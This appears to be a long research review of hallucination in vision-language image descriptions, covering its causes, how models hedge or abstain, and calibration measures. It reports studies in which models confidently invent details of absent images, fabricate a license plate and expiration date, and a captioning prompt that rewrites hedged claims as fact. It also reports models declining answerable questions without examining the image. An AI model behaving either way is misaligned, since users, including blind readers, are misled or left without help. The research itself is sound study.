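Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, argue that CHAIR overstates hallucination in detailed descriptions. They ran it on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 500 MSCOCO photos, checked the flagged objects by hand, and found that more than 55% of the flags were unjustified.

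CHAIR wrongly counted some objects as hallucinated because it matched words carelessly. It counted a passenger when a description mentioned seats for passengers, and a car when a description said there were none. It also counted correct mentions of objects as errors when the labels were incomplete, since human captions often leave out things like a laptop's keyboard, a distant traffic light or the table under the objects. Both problems become more common as descriptions get more detailed, so they could make later text look less accurate than it is.

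False alarms probably do not explain the whole rise. If 55% of the objects flagged from the fourth claim onward in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* were false alarms, and none of those in the first claim were, the corrected rate would still double, from about 4% in the first claim to about 8% from the fourth onward. The false-alarm share in late text could be higher than 55%, which would shrink the gap further. But Chen and colleagues report that their position results hold up under this kind of labeling noise, and the mid-description peak in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* does not depend on CHAIR.

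### Errors that lead to more errors

Zhou and colleagues suggest that mistakes accumulate. A description starts close to the image, but each invented detail makes related ones more likely. For example, a model that invents a kettle may go on to add steam and teacups.

Peng and colleagues tested this by changing one sentence. When LLaVA-1.5 reached the second sentence, they sampled several versions of it and used an object detector to find one without invented objects. The model then continued from that version. Later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than those in the ordinary descriptions. Choosing only the third sentence this way had a similar effect.

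This is good evidence that early text affects later errors, because the model and the image stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the invented object itself caused those errors, because the replacement sentence may also have covered different things or led the description toward parts of the picture that were easier to recognize. Deleting only the false object would be a cleaner test.

Peng and colleagues also applied the filter to every sentence. On a benchmark of detailed descriptions, the share of descriptions containing a hallucinated object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 27.9% to 17.6%. Many errors remained even though the procedure kept removing the ones it detected. The detector may have missed some of these, but error accumulation also cannot explain the first mistake in a description.

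True statements early in a description can also lead to hallucinations later. Zhou and colleagues found that hallucinated objects tend to be ones that often occur together with the other objects in the description. In their example, a model that has correctly mentioned grass may add a sky that is outside the frame. Feng and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 described "several" people and then put the number at five. When they hid the first sentence from the model, its most likely answer became four. They attribute the difference to the earlier wording, though a single example cannot show how common this effect is.

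### Smaller details are harder

Models, like people, usually describe the main things first. Feng and colleagues matched the objects in descriptions of 500 photos to outlines drawn by annotators, and found that objects mentioned later were smaller on average. A model may therefore make more mistakes late in the text simply because smaller objects, such as a spoon on a far counter, are harder to recognize.

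This explanation also fits Hu and colleagues' finding that hallucinations peak in the middle of descriptions. The opening covers prominent objects, the middle adds fine attributes and relations, and the end often makes no specific claims. If length alone caused hallucinations, they should have peaked in the last quarter.

A better test is to change the order of description. When Chen and colleagues prompted models to mention small objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier, and detection methods that rely on position performed close to chance. So hallucinations usually appear late because of what models leave until late, not because of the position itself. However, the prompt may have added some errors, since asking for small objects pushes a model to name some even when it can't make any out.

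If difficulty is the main cause, a model should be able to give more detail without making more errors by looking at each detail separately. Feng and colleagues tried a similar approach, which generates short facts about different parts of the image independently and then has the model combine them. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions scored slightly higher on both coverage and accuracy with this method than with ordinary generation. MiniGPT-4's gained coverage but lost a little accuracy.

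The differences were small, and the scores measure how closely pieces of text match regions of the image instead of counting errors. The results support Feng and colleagues' limited conclusion that more detail does not always mean more hallucination, but they do not show that detail adds no risk.

### Running out of things to describe

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose that models invent details when they have described everything they can recognize but the description still seems incomplete. They studied LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, mostly on 500 MSCOCO photos. All three showed the familiar pattern of hallucinating more in the later parts of a description.

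They first reduced how much there was to describe by cropping 50 photos to a central square with about a third of the original area, and labeled the objects again by hand. Hallucinations then appeared earlier in the descriptions, which should not have happened if length alone were responsible.

They also left the picture whole, put two true sentences about it in the prompt, and asked for other details. Hallucinations again appeared earlier. In a related test, adding one true sentence made them appear earlier, and adding two made them appear earlier still. The prompts had four sentences in every condition, with filler replacing any missing facts, so a longer prompt does not explain the shift.

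Zheng and colleagues read both results as evidence that the models ran out of recognizable content sooner. But the second result fits the previous explanation just as well. If the prompt already covers the stove and the table, a model asked for other details will turn to smaller things. Cropping also cuts objects in half and removes context that could help identify them. The experiments are strong evidence that length is not the only cause, but they do not show whether the models had too little left to describe or whether what was left was harder to describe.

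Another of their tests is closer to the idea of forced completeness. They replaced the end marker of a finished description with "There is also", which made the model name something more. They compared attention maps, which show how strongly the model weighs each part of the image when it produces a word. Hallucinated objects in the original description tended to have maps similar to those of the objects the models were made to add. This similarity identified hallucinations better than position did in all three models. For LLaVA-1.5, a randomly chosen hallucinated object scored higher than a real one 82% of the time on attention similarity and 71% on position.

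The maps for hallucinated objects were typically diffuse, while those for real objects focused on the relevant region. This suggests that the model did not base the hallucinated word on any particular part of the image. It does not show whether the model added the word to complete the description, because failing to recognize a small object could also produce a diffuse map.

#### The same inventions under different prompts

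Hallucinations often recur when the prompt is reworded, which would be unlikely if they were random slips. Zheng and colleagues collected descriptions of each photo using five differently worded prompts and counted how many of the five answers contained each hallucinated object. On average, about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in at least two answers, and about 30% appeared in only one.

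These percentages are based on appearances, not distinct objects, so an object that turns up in all five answers counts five times. Although repetition is common, the same figures imply that between 46% and 68% of the distinct invented objects appeared under only one prompt, depending on how often the repeated objects recurred.

Repeated hallucinations suggest a cause in the image or in what the model associates with it. A photo of a stove may lead a model to mention a kettle however the request is worded. In a related test, Zheng and colleagues asked the models to imagine what lay outside the frame. For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, the imagined objects were good predictors of the objects hallucinated in ordinary descriptions, but for MiniGPT-4 they were only slightly better than chance.

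All three models were small and already old when the study was published, and no comparable cropping and prompting tests exist for current frontier models. Newer models may also behave differently when they run out of things to describe. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that many of them make vague remarks, which are unhelpful but less harmful than invented objects.

### Relying on the text instead of the image

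A language model can describe a plausible kitchen without seeing one. *ADAPT* (2026) reports that generation depends on the image early on, but later depends mainly on patterns learned from text. *CRoPS* (2026) likewise finds that the image influences the next word less as a description goes on.

Hallucination appears to be more common when the model pays little attention to the image. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* groups about 3,000 object words from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions by how strongly the model attended to the image when it wrote them. About 28% of the words in the lowest-attention group were hallucinated, compared with about 9% to 12% in the other groups.

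But low attention to the image may be more a sign that a word comes late in the description than a cause of error. Chen and colleagues examined methods that use attention to detect hallucinations, testing them on objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later. In one test they deleted all the earlier sentences, and in another they replaced them with uninformative text. For LLaVA-1.5, position accounted for 93% of the change in a score based on attention to the image, and 98% of the change in one based on attention to earlier text.

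Relying on earlier text is not always harmful. *AdaIAT* (2026) compares about 22,000 real object words with 9,500 hallucinated ones and finds that the model attended more strongly to the text already written when it generated the real ones. The paper suggests that this is because earlier text can summarize the relevant parts of the image. If that is right, the effect of relying on earlier text depends on whether that text is accurate and whether the model still uses the image for new details.

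#### Descriptions of images that were never there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) show in *Mirage* that models can invent visual details from text habits alone, without an image. They wrote 200 questions that each referred to a picture, such as a request to read a license plate, and sent them without the picture to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing.

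The details were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas license plate reading "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical features that matched the tissue it named.

The common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence made models more likely to describe absent images, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time. This happened less often in ordinary chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but stating that there was one attachment brought the problem back.

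The models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six visual tests when the researchers withheld the images. Some of that accuracy comes from clues in the questions and leaked test data. But GPT-5.1 was more accurate in most categories when the prompt implied that there was an image than when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, even though it had the same information in both cases.

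These results show that a model can produce a fluent, specific description without seeing an image. They do not show that models ignore the images they receive, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim this. The questions are also written as if an image were present, and they usually call for short answers. Still, a model is in a similar situation when it writes the later sentences of a long description. The text has already established a scene, the user has asked for more detail, and the language model can add something plausible whether or not the image supports it.

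### What training contributes

Models learn to describe images from example descriptions, many of which now come from other models. Developers often use a language model to expand short human captions into richer ones. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) found more hallucination in these enriched captions than in standard ones. Training on the enriched captions increased hallucination by 59.5%.

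Training on enriched captions could contribute to every cause proposed above. If a caption mentions a kettle that is not in the photo, the model learns to write "kettle" when it sees a similar kitchen. If the captions always run to several paragraphs, the model also learns to keep going when the picture offers little to describe. Hirota and colleagues' result does not show which of these happens, or how much of the hallucination in current models comes from enriched captions.

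Training rewards can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can earn more reward for coverage just by writing longer descriptions. Rewarding concrete detail near the end of a description may lead the model to replace vague remarks with invented details, unless training also penalizes errors.

Ordinary training may also leave out cases in which a model should hold back. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that the usual training objective never covers the right response to a blank or mismatched image. Additional training on such cases reduced the rate of answers based on invalid images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, and eliminated answers based on blank images. The remaining errors came from mismatched images of the right type, such as a different scan of the same kind. The models also began to decline some questions about valid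 images.

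## How do models differ in hedging and plain assertion?

Models differ widely in how often they say they cannot tell what an image shows. It is less clear whether they also differ in how often they hedge details in long descriptions, because few studies have counted hedges. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) mentions that some models hedge and others use straightforward language, but the only evidence it cites is VizWiz-LF, Huh and colleagues' collection of long answers to blind people's questions.

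### Answers to 600 questions from blind people

The 600 questions come from VizWiz, and each is about a photo taken by the person asking. There are 150 questions of each type: what something is, what it looks like, what its text says, and a mixed group that includes questions needing outside knowledge. Human experts experienced in describing images for blind people wrote one answer per question, spending about four minutes on each. Six models from 2023 and 2024 answered the same questions, bringing the total to 4,200 answers.

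Huh and colleagues sorted the sentences of these answers into eight roles, and a sentence can have up to three:

- confirmation: what the photo shows, as in "appears to be a carton of chocolate soymilk";
- answer: a direct reply to the question, right or wrong;
- answer failure: a statement that the question can't be answered, for example because the expiration date is not visible;
- auxiliary information: something the user did not ask for, such as the size of the carton;
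- auxiliary failure: a statement that the model or describer can't provide such an extra;
- explanation: the reasoning behind an answer or a failure;
- suggestion: usually a request for a better photo;
- miscellaneous: closing remarks and the like.

Researchers labeled 180 answers by hand, and GPT-4 labeled the rest. GPT-4 recognized answer failures about as consistently as the researchers did (F1 of 0.79 against 0.80).

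Crowd workers had marked 230 of the questions as unanswerable, often because the photo was blurry or didn't show the intended subject. The table shows how many answers contained an answer failure or a remark on image quality.

| Source | Words per answer | Answer failure: unanswerable questions | Answer failure: answerable questions | Image quality: unanswerable questions | Image quality: answerable questions |
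|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 73 | 59% | 38% | 67% | 56% |
| Human experts | 41 | 56% | 6% | 50% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27 | 14% | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22 | 42% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| InstructBLIP | 19 | 10% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16 | 14% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| BLIP-2 | 12 | 16% | 8% | 3% | 2% |

On unanswerable questions, GPT-4V admitted failure about as often as the experts did. But it also did so on more than a third of the questions that crowd workers had been able to answer, while the experts rarely did. Gemini almost always gave an answer. When one user asked for the expiration date on a package of non-dairy cheese, GPT-4V replied that the image was too blurry and asked for a clearer one. The expert said the date was not visible, while Gemini gave it as 06 05 2023.

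The "unanswerable" label is not definitive. It reflects a majority vote among ten crowd workers, who took about 36 seconds per answer, and the experts answered 99 of the 230 questions with that label. Some of Gemini's answers to questions labeled "unanswerable" may therefore have been correct.

### A guess and an admission in one answer

Some answers contain both an answer failure and an answer sentence. On unanswerable questions, 64% of GPT-4V's answers contained an answer sentence and 59% contained an answer failure, so at least 23% contained both. The same calculation gives at least 18% for the experts and at least 1% for Gemini.

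One such answer is to a question about how many video games are on a set of shelves. It first states that the exact number is "not fully discernible", then estimates around 11 games on the top shelf, 30 on the middle one and 27 on the bottom one. It concludes that at least 68 are visible and adds that the real number could be higher. Unlike a refusal or a bare "68", this gives a blind reader both a usable estimate and a reason to doubt it.

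Studies disagree about how to count an answer like this. Huh and colleagues count a whole answer as an abstention if it contains a single answer-failure sentence. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with questions about the physics of events in videos, counts a response as an answer if it expresses doubt but still commits to one. The same GPT-4V answers would look less cautious under that rule.

Neither rule counts hedges. VizWiz-LF assigns the same role to "It appears to be a carton of soymilk" and "It is a carton of soymilk." The dataset therefore shows how often models abstain, but measuring how often they hedge would require relabeling the sentences.

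The questions also limit what the dataset can show about free descriptions. A model asked for an expiration date has to read it, guess it or answer that it can't be read. A model describing the package can leave the date out, and the reader won't know whether it was legible.

### Longer answers have more room for doubt

GPT-4V's answers are more than four times as long as Gemini's, which gives them more room for remarks about blur. Across all 600 questions, about 46% of GPT-4V's answers and 7% of Gemini's contained an answer failure. The gap is much smaller per 100 words, at roughly 0.8 answer-failure labels for GPT-4V and 0.45 for Gemini, based on the published label counts.

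The causation could also be reversed, with hedging making answers longer. On unanswerable questions, 84% of GPT-4V's answers included an explanation and 63% a suggestion, compared with 11% and 7% of Gemini's. Stating that a label is unreadable, explaining why and requesting another photo takes more words than just naming a product.

Length is not the whole explanation, though. Qwen-VL-Chat wrote shorter answers than LLaVA-1.5 but admitted failure three times as often on unanswerable questions.

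### What happens when models are told to abstain

In a second experiment, Huh and colleagues told the models to check whether each question was answerable and abstain if not. Here, recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.

| Source | Recall by default | Recall when instructed | Precision by default | Precision when instructed |
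|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Human experts | 0.57 | – | 0.68 | – |

One paragraph of instructions removed most of the difference between the models. LLaVA-1.5 went from abstaining on one in seven unanswerable questions to three in four, so its low default rate came mostly from a tendency to answer rather than an inability to detect bad photos. The instructions also increased abstentions on answerable questions, and precision fell for every model except BLIP-2. They brought little improvement for GPT-4V, which already abstained often.

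GPT-4V's default recall of 0.82 means that it abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions, but the earlier table puts this rate at 59%, and the two figures should measure the same thing. Its abstention rate across all questions is about 47% in both sets of figures, but its rate on answerable questions is about 26% here and 38% in the earlier table. The experts' rate on answerable questions also differs, at either 6% or 16%. Gemini's figures match, so GPT-4V was much more cautious than Gemini in both sets, but it is uncertain how often GPT-4V abstained on questions it should have answered.

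### Hedging in newer models

A search in early December 2026 found no study that counts hedges in long descriptions of ordinary photographs by current Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The closest is *CANVAS* (2026), which compares how three slightly older models describe artworks. Words such as "seems" or "appears" occurred in 8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions, 8% of GPT-5 Mini's and 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

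Interpretive wording such as "suggests" or "evokes" occurred in 46% of Gemini's descriptions, 10% of GPT-5 Mini's and 18% of Claude's. Such wording isn't always hedging. In a description of a painting, "the dark sky suggests grief" interprets the work without expressing doubt about the sky. *VisionTrap* (2025), a study of unanswerable questions about images, treats "suggests" as a hedge, and by that standard Gemini could look like the most tentative of the three.

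Raw word counts are an unreliable measure of hedging here, as in other kinds of text. *VisionTrap* reports that the models' justifications contained "is" 2,033 times and "likely" 123 times, and interprets this as a sign of overconfidence, but "is" also appears in hedged statements such as "it is likely a bus".

*Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) used other language models to describe the style of captions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They described Claude's captions as interpretive and atmospheric, Gemini's as verbose and detailed, and GPT-4o's as short and simple. These descriptions are impressions, not counts of hedges. They do show that a model family's style can change quickly, since the earlier Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote much shorter answers than GPT-4V in VizWiz-LF.

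### Abstention in newer models

More recent evidence on abstention comes mostly from tests with fixed answer options. For *VB*, Tripathi (2026) photographed 100 scenes in and around New York University and then changed one thing in each, for example by moving closer to a sign. Models had to judge whether a claim about the photo was visibly true, visibly false or impossible to decide. All 300 scored items had a clear answer, so every abstention was a mistake.

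*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models as agents that use software tools to answer questions about satellite images. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, without images. The table gives abstention rates on questions that had an answer.

| Test | GPT models | Claude models | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi: photos | GPT-5 26%; GPT-4o 5% | Opus 4.5 6% | 3.1 Pro 5% |
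| *EarthRecord*: recognition questions | GPT-6 Astra 39%; GPT-6.1 Sol 30% | Opus 5.5 4%; Haiku 5.5 32% | 3 Flash 0% |
| *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*: text only | ChatGPT Astra 63%; ChatGPT 5.6 Sol 0.2% | 36% to 49% | 6% |

The company that made a model is a poor guide to how often it abstains. On the Arctic questions, OpenAI's models had both the highest rate and nearly the lowest. Claude models rarely abstained on Tripathi's photos but often did so on the Arctic questions. Even neighboring versions differ, with GPT-6 Sol abstaining in 8% of runs on the satellite questions that needed a map and GPT-6.1 Sol in 46%. Gemini models are the most consistent, with low rates in all three tests.

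A low abstention rate can mean that a model is sure of its answers or that it answers even when unsure. In *EarthRecord*, 12 questions could not be answered from the available evidence, and each model attempted them three times. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly abstained in 35 of the 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5. Opus 5.5 also made few needless abstentions.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model looked carefully. When GPT-6 Astra abstained on a recognition question, it had typically made only two tool calls, and in 95% of those runs it had not viewed an image. It declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts, but Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time, so a model could have answered many of the questions Astra declined by looking.

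On Tripathi's photos, GPT-5 answered 62 fewer items than GPT-4o and was only slightly more accurate on those it did answer (85% compared with 83%). Claude Opus 4.5 abstained about as rarely as GPT-4o but was right only 68% of the time.

*JMed48k* (2026) tested models on questions from Japanese medical licensing exams with the images removed. GPT-5 declined to answer 11% of the time and GPT-5 mini 20%, while the other models almost never declined.

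Some of the variation comes from how a test words the option to abstain. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small open models on foggy and underwater images. In one fog condition, a two-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 85% of questions when the option gave an unclear image as the reason, but on only 53% when the option was "I don't know". Another small model chose the unclear-image option on 96% of clear images. A model writing a long description isn't given an option to abstain, so it has to express doubt unprompted.

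Few studies report rates from real use. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, recorded 549 answerable questions to the VisionPal app. The app abstained on 59, or 11%. That is well below GPT-4V's rate in VizWiz-LF, but the questions and photos also differed.

### One toad, three prompts

In *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, the DAISY Consortium, which promotes accessible publishing, informally compared Gemini Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet on pictures from an open science textbook. The testers found Gemini often concise, GPT-4o balanced, and Claude richly detailed but sometimes verbose. They did not compare hedging, and they describe the exercise as a snapshot, not a full evaluation.

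In one of their examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash described the same photo of a toad under three prompts. When asked to write alt text, it placed the toad on "a concrete surface", and it did the same when given an example of a concise description to follow. When asked to describe the image for a blind person, it wrote that the surface "appears to be concrete or stone" and that the light "seems to be coming from the right". The alt text had the light coming from the left, with no hedge.

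The toad descriptions show that a single model can hedge a detail or state it flatly depending on the request, so a comparison between models needs to keep the prompt the same. Descriptions of one toad cannot show that the word "blind" makes models hedge. The third prompt also produced a longer text than the prompt with the example, and a second run might have come out differently.

### What could produce the differences

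Some prompts forbid hedging. *Mage-VL* (2026), which presents a new multimodal model, includes a captioning prompt that bans "appears to", "seems", "likely", "possibly" and similar words. It gives "appears to be a cat" as a bad example and "a cat" as the correction. The prompt also requires every statement to be verifiable from the image. As a final check, the captioner must delete any hedged wording or rewrite it as fact.

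Of those two remedies, deleting a doubtful cat only lowers coverage, but rewriting it as fact turns a hedged hallucination, like the one in the kitchen description, into a plain one. A model trained on captions written this way would also have few examples of doubt to learn from, however unclear the pictures were. Garg and colleagues' prompt for product photos, which prohibited any mention of blur, was a milder case.

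Preference training is another likely cause. People or other models compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If they prefer decisive answers, hedges will become rarer even if the model gets no better at seeing. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty and so hedge little. This finding fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it describes how the models write and not which stage of training made them write that way.

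Developers also adjust a model's wording after release. In the March 3, 2026 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduces unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", in response to user feedback. The change was aimed at conversation in general, but it could also affect image descriptions. A finding about how "ChatGPT" hedges therefore needs a date and a model version.

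Finally, a model may decline to describe something it can see. One VizWiz user asked for the make, model and license plate of a car. GPT-4V answered that the car "appears to be a Chevrolet Corvette" but withheld the plate for privacy reasons. Gemini called the car a Chevrolet Cavalier and gave the plate as 367WMD. The human expert saw a white Chrysler of unknown model with a blurry plate.

GPT-4V's refusal doesn't show whether it could read the plate, but VizWiz-LF labels it an answer failure, just like a remark about blur. Rules about describing people could make the figures hard to interpret in the same way. A model that must not identify a person from their face might write "a man" or decline, and a reader could mistake either response for an inability to recognize the person. VizWiz-LF has no separate label for such cases, so it can't show how common they are.

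### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, has a section on expressing uncertainty. The rule of thumb is to communicate doubt "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when a mistake could do serious harm. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

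1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A hedged guess is thus better than an abstention if it is right and worse if it is wrong. The ranking alone doesn't determine which a model should choose in advance, since that depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad a mistake would be.

In one example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In the approved reply, the model says it can't quite make out the label and asks for the name of the medication. A flat refusal and "It looks like ibuprofen" both count as violations. "It looks like" is a hedge, so OpenAI evidently does not consider a hedge enough of a warning when the guess is about medicine.

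Developers and users can override the section on uncertainty, which is a default, so a publisher who wants every caption stated as fact can generally have that. These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its release notes.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behavior the company intends its models to have. Its passage on honesty, quoted in the essay *Model Integrity and Character*, states that Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". This aim is broader than OpenAI's ranking, since it would rule out both hedging about an obvious towel and asserting that an object is a cat when it might be a cloth.

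Both companies present these as goals. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way ...". Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec. Tests of this kind are needed to tell whether the guidance has worked.

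The measurements above show that written guidance does not determine how a model behaves. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Astra both come from OpenAI, yet one almost never abstained on the Arctic questions and the other abstained on most of them. OpenAI also wants its models to reduce their uncertainty with reasoning and tools where they can, but GPT-6 Astra had usually not viewed an image when it abstained on a satellite recognition question.

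## Do hedges fall on the details that are wrong?

Nobody seems to have measured this in long image descriptions. Studies of short answers about images, and of long answers without images, suggest that models often express much the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

### Why placement matters more than number

Suppose a description makes 100 claims and 10 of them are false. Model A hedges 8 of the false claims and 9 of the 90 true ones. Model B hedges 5 of the false claims and 45 of the true ones.

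| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged claims | 17 | 50 |
| False claims among the hedged ones | 8 of 17 (47%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| False claims among the plain ones | 2 of 83 (2.4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Model B hedges three times as often as Model A, but its hedges don't help readers find errors. Checking every hedged claim from Model A takes 17 checks and finds 8 of the 10 errors. Doing the same for Model B takes 50 checks and finds 5 errors, no more than 50 randomly chosen claims would contain on average.

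The likelihood ratio expresses this difference in one number:

likelihood ratio = share of false claims with a hedge ÷ share of true claims with a hedge

Model A: (8 ÷ 10) ÷ (9 ÷ 90) = 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8

Model B: (5 ÷ 10) ÷ (45 ÷ 90) = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

The ratio multiplies the odds that a claim is false. Before the reader looks at the wording, those odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. A hedge from Model A raises them to 8 to 9, the 47% probability in the table, while a hedge from Model B leaves them unchanged.

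Even well-placed hedges fall mostly on true claims when errors are rare. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 1.5% of Gemini-3-Pro's claims about nature photos are wrong. If it hedged as selectively as Model A, a hedged claim about a nature photo would be false 11% of the time. For film frames, where about 9% of claims are wrong, the figure would be 44%. Finding that a hedged detail is correct is therefore little evidence that the model hedges badly.

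In the kitchen description from the first section, one of the six hallucinated claims is hedged (the cat), and so is one of the five supported claims (the towel). The likelihood ratio is 0.83, so hedged claims in this description are no more likely to be hallucinated than unhedged ones. Eleven claims are far too few to judge a model by.

Some methods only count hedges. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the number of hedge words by the total number of tokens and uses the result as one of four signs that a model's answer is unreliable. If the two descriptions above were equally long, Model B's would score about three times as high on this measure as Model A's, although each contains 10 errors.

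### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between the confidence expressed in claims and how often they are true. Of all the claims that a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% are true. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort claims into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare confidence with accuracy in each:

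ECE = sum over all bins of (claims in the bin ÷ all claims) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. To apply the formula to hedges, someone first has to assign them numbers. Suppose a hedge stands for 70% confidence and a plain assertion for 99%:

Model A: 0.17 × |0.53 − 0.70| + 0.83 × |0.976 − 0.99| ≈ 0.04

Model B: 0.50 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.50 × |0.90 − 0.99| ≈ 0.15

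The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each wording. If both wordings stood for 90%, Model B would have an ECE of exactly 0. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) notes that experts disagree about what probability a given phrase expresses, and that context changes it. For example, "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history".

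Calibration also doesn't measure whether a model can tell its right claims from its wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors.

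The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When confidence has only two levels, hedged and plain, Model A scores 0.85 and Model B scores 0.5.

When a model can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, withholding doubtful answers also removes many correct ones. For factual questions without images, Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for this discrimination mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough answers to cut the error rate to 5% also removes 52% of the right ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. Hedging the doubtful answers instead would keep that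 information available, provided the hedges fall on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Confidence that models state as a number

Most studies of confidence in multimodal models ask the model a question about an image and have it state its confidence as a percentage with its answer. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models this way. The table shows results for five of them on MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images from many academic subjects, and MathVision, which has math problems with diagrams.

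| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |

Most of the models were overconfident. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4.1 that comes to about 97% on both tests, even though its accuracy was 22 percentage points lower on the second. Average confidence can't exceed this sum, so o3's was at most 78% on the first test and 67% on the second. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use images during their reasoning, which Xuan and colleagues suggest is why they were better calibrated. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that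 this training was the cause.

The researchers also gave models the same problems as text and as images. On math problems, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.007 with text and 0.111 with images, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's rose from 0.008 to 0.353. Models also solve fewer of the problems when they come as images, so part of the rise could come from confidence staying the same while accuracy falls. Either way, these two models' confidence is a worse guide to accuracy when the math problems are images. Across all subjects in that test, o3 was slightly better calibrated with images than with text.

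### Training models to doubt what they cannot see clearly

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, tried to link a model's confidence to how visible an object is. They located the object that a question was about, traced its outline and added random noise to that part of the image, leaving the rest clear. The amount of noise depended on the confidence that they wanted the model to state:

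noise steps = maximum steps × (1 − target confidence ÷ 100)

The model first learned to give the target figure for each altered image. A second stage of training taught it to prefer that figure to its opposite, for example 80% to 20%. (At a target of 50% the two figures are the same, so the second stage teaches nothing there.)

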